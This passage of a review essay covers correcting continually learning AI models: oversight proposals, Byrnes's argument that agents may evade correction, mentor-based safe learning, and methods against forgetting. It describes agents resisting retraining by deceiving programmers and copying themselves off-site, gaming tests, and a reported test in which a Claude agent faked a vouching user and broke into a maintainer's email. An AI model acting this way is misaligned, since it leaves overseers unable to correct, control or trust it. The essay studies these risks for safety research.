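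Oversight would depend heavily on where the models run. If companies host every copy, they can watch for changes and reverse them, and it seems reasonable to hold the companies responsible. But they would also be monitoring what each person teaches an assistant, which raises privacy concerns. If the copies run on users' own machines, neither the company nor a regulator may know how they have changed.

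The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes replacing one-off approval with continuous certification, in which regulators can see a model's behaviour in real time, though it does not describe any of its proposals as fully developed. Wilf-Townsend mentions another option, regulating how developers allow their models to change. This looks more practical because a learning procedure can stay the same while the models it produces change, so a regulator could examine the procedure before release. The regulator would still need something like Pacchiardi and colleagues' sandboxes to find out what the procedure tends to produce.

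### Benefits that these researchers accept

Subramani and colleagues also see benefits, mainly faster alignment training. If an agent behaves badly in an unfamiliar situation, its developer could quickly make a lasting correction. They think this could be more robust than the usual quick fix of adding a line to the agent's instructions. A correction the model had learned could carry over to other products, unlike the instructions OpenAI added in Codex.

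Written memories would also let a monitor check what an agent knows and has concluded, as well as what it is doing now. One commenter on the third post suggested that an agent's choice of what to remember may be harder to fake than its answers, though an agent that knew people were reading its notes might write them with those readers in mind. Memory could also improve an agent's reports about itself. If a developer asks an agent to admit to mistakes, the agent may no longer have access to the reasoning that led to them. An honest agent with a good record of its past actions could explain them better.

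Subramani and colleagues doubt, however, that a method good at teaching skills will necessarily be good at teaching values. The health assistant's case suggests why. It could learn the name of a new drug from a single correction, and anyone could check that it had. Learning when reassurance is justified takes many cases, and often nobody reports their outcomes. If most continual learning is like this, an agent's abilities will improve faster than its developer can correct its values, and each new correction will have to work on a more capable system.

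## The case that correction comes too late for the worst errors

Researchers disagree about who should correct an AI system and how quickly, but most assume that someone will still be able to correct it after it goes wrong. A fourth group doubts this for the worst errors. Some actions do harm that no later update can undo, and a capable agent might anticipate correction and plan to avoid it.

### Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton

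Steven Byrnes, who has worked for years on aligning reinforcement learning agents, makes this case in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He accepts Silver and Sutton's forecast that powerful AI will learn mostly from its own experience. But he expects their approach to produce an agent that doesn't care whether people live or die and cooperates only as long as it benefits from doing so.

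Researchers already correct such agents much as developers correct language models. When an agent does something they didn't intend, they switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, one agent learned to collect points by spinning in circles. Its programmers could reward it for passing waypoints along the course, or remove the objects that earn the points. Byrnes thinks this is a great approach today and will remain one for a while.

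Correction stops working once an agent can plan around its programmers' intervention as it would any other obstacle. An agent that expects its programmers to switch it off could hide its aims, gather resources, and copy itself to computers they don't control.

An agent may resist correction even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. In his chapter *The technical alignment problem*, revised in January 2026, Byrnes imagines an agent whose aim is to cure cancer. It sees its programmer open her laptop and predicts that it will stop working on cancer if she reprograms it. That would make a cure less likely, so tricking her serves its aim better than letting her proceed.

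The loop could also conceal the danger. When an agent tries to deceive people and fails, they get a warning, but programmers who retrain it until the attempts stop may remove only the warning. So Byrnes expects a long run of impressive and profitable agents, followed by a rather sharp turn for the worse. If he is right, OpenAI's success in correcting GPT-6 Astra is weak evidence that the same methods will work on a much more capable model. His argument has a weakness, because a long run of successful fixes fits it just as well as it fits the view that the loop will keep working.

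Byrnes doesn't think Silver and Sutton's two-level scheme, in which users' feedback adjusts the agent's reward, would help. A powerful agent could raise a user's step count by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker or forcing her to exercise, and it could raise her reported satisfaction by threatening her. He calls the possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that a clever way of choosing between them is no use because all of them are dangerous. Silver and Sutton hope that signs of distress would change the reward in time, but this assumes that the agent lets people send those signs.

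Rewarding only short-term results would remove much of the agent's reason to seize control, but also the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. A commenter on the post suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to build extremely capable systems. Byrnes thinks that a solution probably exists but that nobody has one yet.

He limits the argument to agents that learn mainly by reinforcement. He argues that today's language models get most of their abilities, and much of their ordinary decency, from imitating human text. In a comment under the post, he suggested that the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 was a minor training problem that companies would soon fix. About a year and a half later, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of deception. He may have been too optimistic about language models, or reinforcement learning may now shape them more than it did then.

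### A wrong reward and a wrong estimate

The agents Byrnes has in mind have a reward function, which scores what has happened, and a learned value function, which estimates the reward a plan would bring. The reward function can't score a plan the agent has only imagined, so the agent chooses plans by the value function's estimate. After each outcome, training moves that estimate closer to the reward.

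The reward itself can be wrong. A programmer who rewards an agent for code that passes its tests also rewards it for replacing the tests with ones that always pass. Byrnes calls this reward hacking, specification gaming, or outer misalignment.

The agent's estimate can be wrong even when the reward is right, because the agent learned the estimate from situations it has been in. Byrnes calls this goal misgeneralisation, or inner misalignment. A more inventive agent will more often make plans that lead to situations the estimate doesn't cover.

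Suppose the health assistant also looks after a clinic's computers. Its reward function would correctly give −1,000 for copying itself to an outside server. But this never came up in training, and the plan resembles the ordinary backups that earned it small rewards, so it estimates a reward of +5. When it copies itself, it immediately receives the −1,000 and training corrects the estimate, but the update doesn't reach the copy already on the outside server.

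Byrnes's clearest examples involve people. Many people never try a highly addictive drug, even though their brains would find it very rewarding, because they think it's a bad plan. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, which blocks the reward. Both choices are sensible from the person's point of view, but if an agent did the same, a programmer who relied on rewards to shape it would see it avoiding or disabling the mechanism meant to correct it.

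### Too much updating or too little

Byrnes describes the choice between these failures as a dilemma in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He uses "sculpting" to mean the process by which rewards reshape what an agent wants. Too much sculpting fits the agent's motives so closely to the reward that they also fit the reward's flaws, while too little lets the agent keep its early mistakes.

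Suppose the health assistant can respond to a worrying symptom by warning the user, by reassuring her without grounds, or by reassuring her and then blocking her complaint. It picks the response with the highest estimate, and each night training moves every estimate halfway towards the reward. The reward is based on complaints, so it wrongly favours blocking them. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Warn | Reassure | Block complaint |
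|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate at release | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| After one night | 6 | 4.5 | 5 |
| After two nights | 7 | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| Reward | 8 | 3 | 10 |

At release, the assistant reassures people, a mistake left over from training. After one night of updates, it warns them, as its developer intended. After a second night, it blocks complaints, and further updates only strengthen that preference.

The developer should stop after the first night, but she could only know this if she knew which response was right, and then she could write a better reward. There may also be no good moment to stop. If the estimate for blocking complaints starts at 4 instead of 0, it reaches 7 after one night, and the assistant goes straight from one fault to the other. Byrnes expects cases like this. He thinks an agent would learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because the bad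 score comes from people's annoyance.

But stopping early may make the agent's final desires depend on accidents, such as the order in which it learned things. Byrnes worries more that the agent's concepts will change. Suppose programmers find the concept of human flourishing inside an agent, make it the agent's strongest desire and lock it in place. As the agent keeps learning about the world, the associations that make up the concept shift. A person who meets a strange new case can think it over and consult their moral feelings, but the agent may have none. A commenter on the post was less worried, pointing out that models like Claude already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases. The commenter added that people get much of their morality from culture instead of instinct, and that instinct did not stop most of them from accepting slavery.

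The agent might also stop the updates itself. It could avoid situations that would change what it wants, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes, or it could alter its own learning rate. He considers this a strong default for agents with aims about the distant future. For example, a man in a long campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is. But Byrnes doesn't consider it inevitable, since people often welcome the ways they change as they get older.

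A continual learning model that trains on its users' feedback every night keeps adapting to the flaws in that feedback. A frozen model keeps the mistakes from its training, but if it has a written memory, it can still learn about the world without its values changing.

An agent has to keep learning facts, but Byrnes suggests that its developers could pause changes to what it wants, at least in some situations. He thinks human compassion works a little like this, because people learn it in one another's company and mostly don't unlearn it when they are alone and could get away with something. The idea is hard to apply to language models because they hold facts and values in the same weights.

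Developers could freeze all the weights and let the model keep new facts as text. In the discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes predicts that this would fail for any large body of new ideas. He thinks a model that had never seen linear algebra could not make progress in the subject just from textbooks in its context. Another participant thought the model might manage by writing itself good explanations. Nobody has run the experiment. If Byrnes is right, a model can learn a large body of new ideas only by changing the weights that also hold its values.

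### When one decision can cost everything

Christiano's low-stakes argument limits regret to about ρk√T, where ρ is the most that one decision can lose, k is the latency in decisions and T is the number of decisions. If a single decision can lose everything, and losing everything counts as 1, then ρ is 1. Even with the shortest possible latency, k = 1, the limit over a million decisions is 1,000, which rules nothing out because it is a thousand times more than there is to lose. Cutting the latency from 1,000 decisions to 1 lowers the limit but makes nobody safer, because no update can use the result of a decision before the system has made it.

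A low average error rate isn't enough either. A learner whose total mistakes grow with the square root of the number of decisions makes about 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions, an error rate of 0.1%. But if each mistake has an independent 1% chance of causing an irreparable disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%.

Faster updates still help when several near misses usually precede a disaster, because a system that learns from the first may avoid the disaster. But some disasters happen without any near misses, and an agent that plans to evade correction would try to hide the near misses it has.

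Whether correction comes too late also depends on whose loss counts. If the health assistant's bad advice kills a user, no update will help her, but the developer can still correct the assistant for everyone else. Across many users, this can be a low-stakes situation in Christiano's sense, even though it is terrible for her. The argument for relying on correction fails completely only for errors that end people's ability to make corrections, as when an agent escapes their control.

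### Asking before acting

An agent can learn to avoid an error without making it if somebody tells it what to do. Without such help, no learning rule can guarantee a good result in some situations. Suppose one of two actions leads to a high reward forever and the other to a low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without trying one. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the Heaven or Hell problem.

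*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, Plaut, Zhu and Russell, studied an agent with a mentor. At each step the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities. The agent never sees the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and its own. Under ordinary guarantees, total regret can grow as long as the average shrinks. Here, both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks must approach zero as the number of steps grows.

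Their main assumption is that advice carries over between similar situations. If the agent is in situation s and uses the advice the mentor gave in situation s′, then

extra risk ≤ L × distance between s and s′

where L is a fixed number. A 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, for example, probably carries much the same risk as a 3 mm spot.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe even when the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own right answer. The agent can't ask about most of them, so it has to guess.

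They therefore add a second assumption, that the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known family simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The agent then runs an ordinary learning algorithm, which proposes an action at each step. Before taking it, the agent looks for the most similar past situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action. If even that one is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks again. It also asks at random now and then, so that the algorithm keeps learning. The algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the threshold limits how bad each one can be:

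total extra risk ≤ L × ε × number of mistakes

With L = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and 20 mistakes, the total is at most 2%. A smaller ε makes the agent safer, but it has to ask more often.

The 2025 paper extends this from avoiding catastrophe to doing well in general, in a world where actions have permanent effects and nobody resets the agent. It compares the rewards on the agent's path with those on the mentor's, so an agent that ends up in Hell still falls short even if it acts as well as possible there. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average shortfall and the rate at which it asks for help both approach zero. The agent learns throughout its deployment, and the correction comes before the action. This disproves the claim that no feedback loop can handle irreversible errors, at least where the assumptions hold.

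### Whether large models meet the assumptions

The guarantee improves very slowly when situations differ in many ways. The limit on the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks like 1 divided by the (2n + 2)th root of T, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation and T is the number of steps. Ignoring constant factors, the limit over a million steps is about 3% for one dimension, 53% for ten and 93% for a hundred. With ten dimensions, the agent would have to take 10⁴⁴ steps before the limit fell to 1%.

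Language models represent a piece of text with thousands of numbers, although far fewer differences may matter. These figures are also worst cases for an agent with no prior knowledge. Plaut and colleagues expect that data from before deployment could greatly improve them, and a pretrained model has plenty of such data.

The agent also has to recognise every unfamiliar situation it meets, which the researchers call a major open problem. Text makes this especially hard, because a command that deletes a temporary folder can differ by a few characters from one that deletes a company's records. A good measure of distance would put those two commands far apart, but building one requires knowing which differences are dangerous.

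A mentor is easiest to imagine where a professional already supervises the work, such as a surgeon who stands by to take over from a machine. Someone overseeing thousands of coding agents can't answer them all, and may not understand a plan proposed by a much more capable system. The guarantee is only that the agent will be nearly as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor for an application is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid that application.

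The biggest gap in the theorems is that they leave out the agent's motives. They assume an agent that has no aims of its own and asks whenever the rule requires it, so they cover errors that come from ignorance. Byrnes's agent, by contrast, knows what its programmers want but plans to do something else. OpenAI complained partly that GPT-6.1 Astra was willing to exceed its instructions without checking back.

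Developers could run the familiarity check outside the model, where the model can't skip it. The check would still limit the harm from each mistake. But the limit on the number of mistakes depends on the learner trying to imitate the mentor, and a model with other aims might do a little harm at every step. If the check allows up to 0.1% of extra risk per step, it gives no protection over a million steps.

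### Whether the stakes are still low

In November 2026, Christiano himself warned that the stakes may not stay low. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), a report for Forbes Australia, quotes him telling an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could no longer stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk for the next year alone is closer to 10% than to 1%.

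His 2021 argument only covered low-stakes situations, so the warning doesn't contradict it. His reasons resemble Byrnes's, but he applies them to the systems companies are building now. Training rewards models for high scores, and they are learning to game the grading. He expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he doubts that any single current method has a better than even chance of controlling a superintelligence.

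His main example in Field comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When the project's maintainer stood in its way, the agent created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code, and it broke into the maintainer's email. So a language model can already plan around a person who is in its way. But the maintainer was not trying to retrain the agent, and people found out what it had done.

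Christiano's percentages are judgements, and Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. Settling the matter would take more specific evidence, starting with whether any current model could do something irreparable if it tried. A developer could train a copy of its best model to escape or to resist being switched off, then test it against the company's real defences in a controlled exercise. If the copy succeeded, the stakes would no longer be low.

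Failure would be weaker evidence, but still better than good behaviour in an ordinary test. Christiano said in a later lecture that systems can detect when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

It also matters whether developers would notice a real attempt in time. Some evidence comes from how long each incident took to discover, who discovered it, and whether anyone could reverse the damage. OpenAI needed a week to learn that its models had been involved in the breach of Hugging Face, and a model could copy itself elsewhere in far less time. It would be more reasonable to treat the stakes as low if monitors stopped the next ten such attempts within minutes, and less reasonable if outsiders kept finding them first. Christiano told Patel that companies' risk assessment is probably not mature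 enough to notice when things start to go wrong.

He also thinks AI companies' security is too weak. If a company held back a dangerous model, someone might steal it, and the company couldn't retrain the stolen copy. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. This pause would not speed up correction, but it would extend the period in which developers can still correct their mistakes.

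## Can large models update their weights without losing what they know?

A model that learns every day can correct its errors faster than one that its developer replaces every few weeks, but this helps only if each update leaves the rest of the model intact. Since 2025, researchers have taught new skills and facts to models with a few billion weights while causing little forgetting, though only over short series of updates. Nobody has published a comparable result for a flagship model that has learned from months of use.

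### Penalties, replay and added modules

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning for language models, sorts the established methods into three families. Some penalise changes to weights that matter for old tasks, some keep training on old data, and some put new learning into separate weights.

The best-known penalty is elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. Suppose a network has learned task A and now has to learn task B. Instead of minimising only the loss on B, training minimises

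loss = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

where the sum runs over all the weights and

- L_B(θ) is the ordinary loss on task B when the network has weights θ;
- θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_i is the value it had after training on A;
- F_i is the weight's importance for A, which the method estimates from how sharply the network's predictions on A's data change when the weight moves (statisticians call this the Fisher information);
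- λ sets how strongly the penalty counts against learning B.

The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, stiff for the important ones and loose for the rest. It works best in cases like the two-weight model of machine wear. The first weight applies to both machines, and training on machine A has brought it to 2. The second applies only to machine B, so its importance for A is zero and it can move freely. Training on B then leaves the first weight at 2 and raises the second to 3, and the model gets both machines right. If the model has only the first weight, no value is right for both machines. With a penalty as strong as the pull of the new data, the weight settles at 3.5, which is wrong for both.

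The method therefore needs spare capacity and an F that picks out the right weights. In a large network F is a rough guide, because it treats each weight separately although weights work in combination. *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) compared eight methods on a small test in which a network learns to recognise handwritten digits a few at a time. Networks trained with elastic weight consolidation forgot substantially, as did those trained with any other method that gave no information about which task the network was doing. Networks that received a strong signal about the task forgot nothing. A language model has an advantage over these small networks, since its input usually reveals a good deal about the task.

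Replay is a more direct method, in which the developer mixes old examples into the new training data so that the loss keeps counting mistakes on old tasks. But the developer has to store the old examples, which may be private, and there are more of them every day. If each day's training replayed one example from every earlier day, a thousand days would require about half a million replayed examples to teach a thousand new ones. Developers can replay a sample instead, but then they replay each old example less and less often. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) adds that modern models go through many rounds of training, and that preserving the results of all of them by replay is delicate.

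The most popular way to add separate weights is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original network and learns a small correction to some of its weight tables. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can build the correction by multiplying two thin tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together hold about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

Removing the correction restores the original model exactly. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) treats this as a decisive advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. When a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model was fine-tuned on mathematics, its scores on three general tests fell substantially. But removing the correction also removes whatever the model learned from it. While attached, the correction affects the model's response to every input, and Lin and colleagues found that a model can forget a great deal in that state. A developer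 could train one module for each task and attach only the relevant one, but the system would then need a way to choose the module for each request, and everyday requests aren't sorted by task.

### Updating a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues tried to get the benefits of separate weights without dividing experience into tasks. They built a model with 1.3 billion weights in which a memory of one million slots replaces part of one layer. Each slot holds 1,024 trainable numbers. For each token, the layer looks up the best-matching slots and blends their contents into its output.

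Training every slot that a new fact touches still causes forgetting, because some of these slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore rank the slots with a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

score = share of lookups in this batch × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

Here N is the number of batches in a sample of general text, set at 1,000, and n is how many of those batches use the slot. A slot that accounts for 2% of the lookups for a new fact and appears in 900 of the general batches scores about 0.002. Another slot that accounts for 0.5% of the lookups but appears in only 4 general batches scores about 0.026, so it gets priority. Training changes the 500 highest-scoring slots and nothing else in the model.

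They then taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time. To measure forgetting, they tested it on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA, and 11% after sparse memory finetuning. The model learned the new facts at least as well with sparse memory finetuning as with the other two methods. A second experiment, with 1,824 passages from Wikipedia, showed a similar pattern.

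The 11% is weaker evidence about strong models, because an ordinary version of this small model initially scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on Natural Questions and so had little knowledge of that kind to lose. The experiment was also too short to show what happens when the memory fills up. If every fact needed 500 slots of its own, 2,000 facts would fill all one million. Facts can share slots, and training 25 slots was enough for some facts. At 25 slots per fact, the memory would hold 40,000 facts, but a busy assistant could still encounter that many in a day.

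Developers can add such a memory to a model that has already been trained. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, took a Qwen model with half a billion weights and replaced parts of three layers with memory slots. This damaged the model, so they trained the new slots on general conversations until it recovered, and then taught it new facts. It learned them quickly with little forgetting, whereas ordinary fine-tuning made it worse at mathematics. But the best rule for choosing slots depended on the data. Lin and colleagues' rule preserved more on one set of questions, while a rule that favours unexpectedly active slots did better on another. A developer who can't predict what users will teach a model would not know which rule to use.

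### Learning from the model's own answers

How much a model forgets depends on where its training examples come from, as well as where the network stores them. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates answers from another source, with on-policy reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-weight robot model on picking up a can. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left old abilities nearly unchanged, while fine-tuning damaged them substantially. The difference was greatest in mathematics.

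Their explanation uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose a request has two correct answers, and the original model gives the first 60% of the time, the second 20% of the time and a wrong answer 20% of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers, and might bring the probabilities to 74%, 25% and 1%. Fine-tuning on examples that all use the second answer might bring them to 1%, 98% and 1%. Both models are now right 99% of the time. But the divergence, found by adding up

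original probability × ln(original probability / new probability)

over the answers, is 0.43 for the first and 2.74 for the second. The fine-tuned model has abandoned an answer that was perfectly good.

In a toy experiment with images, this divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much networks forgot, compared with 71% in the language models. The total change in the weights, with each change scaled by that weight's Fisher information, accounted for only 58% in the toy experiment. Elastic weight consolidation penalises much the same quantity, which may be one reason it protects old abilities imperfectly.

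Reinforcement learning isn't uniquely good at preventing forgetting, though. The toy network forgot even less when the researchers worked out which correct labels were closest to its existing behaviour and fine-tuned it on those. They don't yet know why a large shift on a new task harms performance on old ones, or whether the relationship holds in frontier models.

Staying close to the original model has both benefits and drawbacks when correcting its faults. On-policy reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already gives at least occasionally. If the health assistant warns people about a dangerous symptom in 1 conversation out of 10,000, and training samples eight answers to each question, the samples will include a good answer for fewer than 1 question in 1,000. Someone would have to show the assistant examples of good answers.

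*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use an expert's examples while still training on the model's own answers. One copy of the model, the student, answers a question without help. Another copy, the teacher, sees the same question along with an expert's answer. At each token of the student's answer, training moves the student's predictions towards those the teacher would have made at that point. The student thus learns from the expert's answer through the teacher's predictions, which stay close to the student's own wording. On a tool-use task, the original model solved 42% of the problems alone and all of them when it could see an expert's answer.

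Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tested the method on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. In each cell of the table, the first number is accuracy on the new task and the second is the average over six tests of older abilities.

| | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
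| Fine-tuning, then repair | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

"Repair" means further training that pulls the fine-tuned model back towards the original on general requests. The self-distilled model learned more than either alternative in all three subjects and forgot less. When the researchers taught the three skills in sequence, the self-distilled model kept the earlier ones, but the fine-tuned model lost each skill once training moved on to the next.

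After the chemistry training, the self-distilled model's average score on old abilities was only 1 point lower, but its score for following instructions had fallen from 74.3 to 66.8. Ordinary fine-tuning cut that score to 35.3. Following instructions is closer to what alignment requires than the abilities measured by the other five tests, so a developer who relied on the average could miss the most important loss.

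The method also taught the model facts about natural disasters in 2025 that occurred after its training data ended. The model then answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after fine-tuning on questions and answers and 9% after training on the articles alone. It also answered 98% of questions that required combining the new facts, such as which countries had needed international aid. But a model without this training scored 91% and 100% on the same two sets of questions when it received the right article with each one, so written memory might make such updates unnecessary.

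Self-distillation takes about two and a half times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It works better in larger models, because it depends on how well the teacher learns from an example in its context. On the chemistry task, a model with 3 billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with fine-tuning, but one with 7 billion did 4 points better and one with 14 billion did 7 points better. This trend is encouraging for flagship models, though three sizes are little evidence to extrapolate from.

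Some of the method's weaknesses directly affect learning from use. The student sometimes picks up phrases such as "Based on the text..." from a teacher that was shown a text the student couldn't see. Training became unstable when the teacher was simply the latest version of the student, because small random changes fed back on themselves, so the teacher instead uses a slow-moving average of the student's past weights. Large changes were also difficult, such as getting a model that answers directly to reason in writing first. The method also needs expert answers, which users rarely supply.

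*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a variant that replaces the expert's answer with feedback from the environment, such as an error message. Cursor uses the same idea when it trains Composer towards the predictions it makes with a hint. So a commercial model is already trained partly with a form of self-distillation, although Cursor applies it before each release.

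### Models that design their own updates

In these methods a researcher decides what the model should study. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) gives part of that decision to the model. Its system, SEAL, reads a passage and writes its own study notes, mostly statements that follow from the text. Fine-tuning on the notes changes its weights. It then answers questions without seeing the passage, and reinforcement learning rewards it for writing notes that lead to better answers. This raised its accuracy from 33.5% to 47.0%, and its notes worked better than notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

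The reward covers only questions about the new passage, so it does not penalize notes that damage older knowledge. Zweiger and colleagues found that accuracy on earlier passages declined as they applied more updates in sequence.

They also used SEAL for test-time training, in which a model temporarily adjusts its weights for each problem. The problems were visual puzzles with a few solved examples and a new one to solve. SEAL chose how to vary the examples and how hard to train on them. It succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% for a model that hadn't been trained to make these choices and 0% for one that only read the examples. The trial was very small, using a 1-billion-weight model and eight test puzzles that the researchers had picked because a model of this size could solve them with the right training. A model that discards its changes after each problem keeps its earlier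 knowledge but retains nothing it learned from the problem.

The model in the November 2026 paper *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* makes lasting changes to its weights without training. It uses its graded answers to identify errors, then edits the weights responsible. Its edit raised its accuracy on unseen problems by 6.6 points. Over eight consecutive sessions its accuracy only rose, partly because it tests edits on practice problems and submits only those that help. When it repaired a damaged copy of itself, it restored more than 80% of the original accuracy on image tasks. Smaller models in one family either made no edits or broke themselves.

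This result is striking, and the model, with 27 billion weights, is larger than those in the other experiments. But choosing edits because they help with one kind of practice problem doesn't protect the model from forgetting abilities that those problems don't test. Eight sessions are also few compared with the number of updates a working assistant would need.

### Fast weights, slow weights and context

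Other researchers want to build continual learning into the network's design. In Google's Nested Learning, some layers change immediately in response to new information, while others change slowly and so preserve what the model already knows. The brain inspired this design: the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex adjusts gradually. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard designs on several benchmarks in versions with between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights.

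The publication Transformer pointed out that Google's tests showed HOPE was better at keeping memories, but did not show whether it could learn new skills in real-world settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea already existed and probably makes models "forget a little bit less". He also said that models with several learning systems are hard to control because nobody knows which system is making the mistakes. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, told an investor that Nested Learning might be enough for continual learning, but that he doubted it.

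A University of Alberta group has tried a similar division of labour on video games and simulated robots, with a system called FAME. It is described in *强化学习大本营新作*, a September 2026 article from the Chinese technology news site Leiphone. For each new task, a fast learner uses a statistical test to choose whether to start from the system's long-term knowledge, from the previous task or from scratch. A slow learner then merges the result into the long-term knowledge while trying to minimise forgetting, which it measures mainly in situations that mattered for the old tasks. FAME learned faster and forgot less than six other methods, and its lead grew as the tasks went on. Old knowledge can hinder new learning, and the statistical test addresses this problem, which the language-model experiments mostly leave out.

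Some networks use fast weights, a fixed-size memory into which they compress everything they have read. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (Zhang, Ta and colleagues, 2026) treats each change to that memory as a small training step. On this view, in-context learning, like updating weights, involves choosing what to keep and what to overwrite.

Stephanie Chan has proposed that the two kinds of learning could help each other. In a 2026 talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, she presented new results on whether a model that learns well from its context forgets less when its weights change. She reasons that such a model can infer its current task more accurately, so training can direct each update at the weights that matter for that task. For example, if the health assistant can tell from a conversation that it is talking to a vet, a correction about dog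 medicine need not change what it tells people about human medicine. According to the title, in-context learning can reduce forgetting, but the abstract gives no figures, so it is hard to know whether the effect is large enough to matter in practice.

The digit experiments in *Context Channel Capacity* support the same conclusion, since the methods that forgot nothing were the ones that had information about which task they were performing. But *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that forgetting also happens within a context, because later tasks interfere with earlier ones. A longer context reduces only the random part of this interference. The interference is worst between statistically similar tasks, which a model is also most likely to confuse when it infers which task it is facing.

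### Continual backpropagation and Sutton's claim

Even a model that never forgot anything could become unable to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues showed this by training networks on thousands of tasks in a row. In one experiment, each task was to distinguish two kinds of image. Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% at the 2,000th task, about the same as for a network without hidden layers.

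Their remedy is continual backpropagation. (Backpropagation is the standard procedure for computing the slopes that training follows.) The algorithm keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes to the units after it. At regular intervals, it resets a very small fraction of the least useful units to random values. It sets their outgoing weights to zero so that the change doesn't immediately disturb the network's predictions, and it protects them from another reset until they have had time to learn. The network therefore always has some units that are as ready to learn as they were at the start of training.

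In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode from October 2026, Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm. He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They aim to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

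As it stands, continual backpropagation treats the loss of plasticity, which is a different problem from forgetting. It could make forgetting worse. If the health assistant had a few units that mattered only for a rare tropical disease, and no user asked about it for a year, those units would look useless and the algorithm might reset them. Measuring what each unit contributes might also help to decide which parts of a network to protect, and Sutton may have such an extension in mind. But the published tests used image recognition and simulated robots, so his claim about a cure is still a forecast for large language models.

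Sutton and Javed also argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent's approximations always need updating. If they are right, an agent with limited capacity can't keep everything, and a sensible goal would be to forget what matters least. Somebody would have to decide which of a system's values matter most, because how often a value comes into play is a poor guide to its importance.

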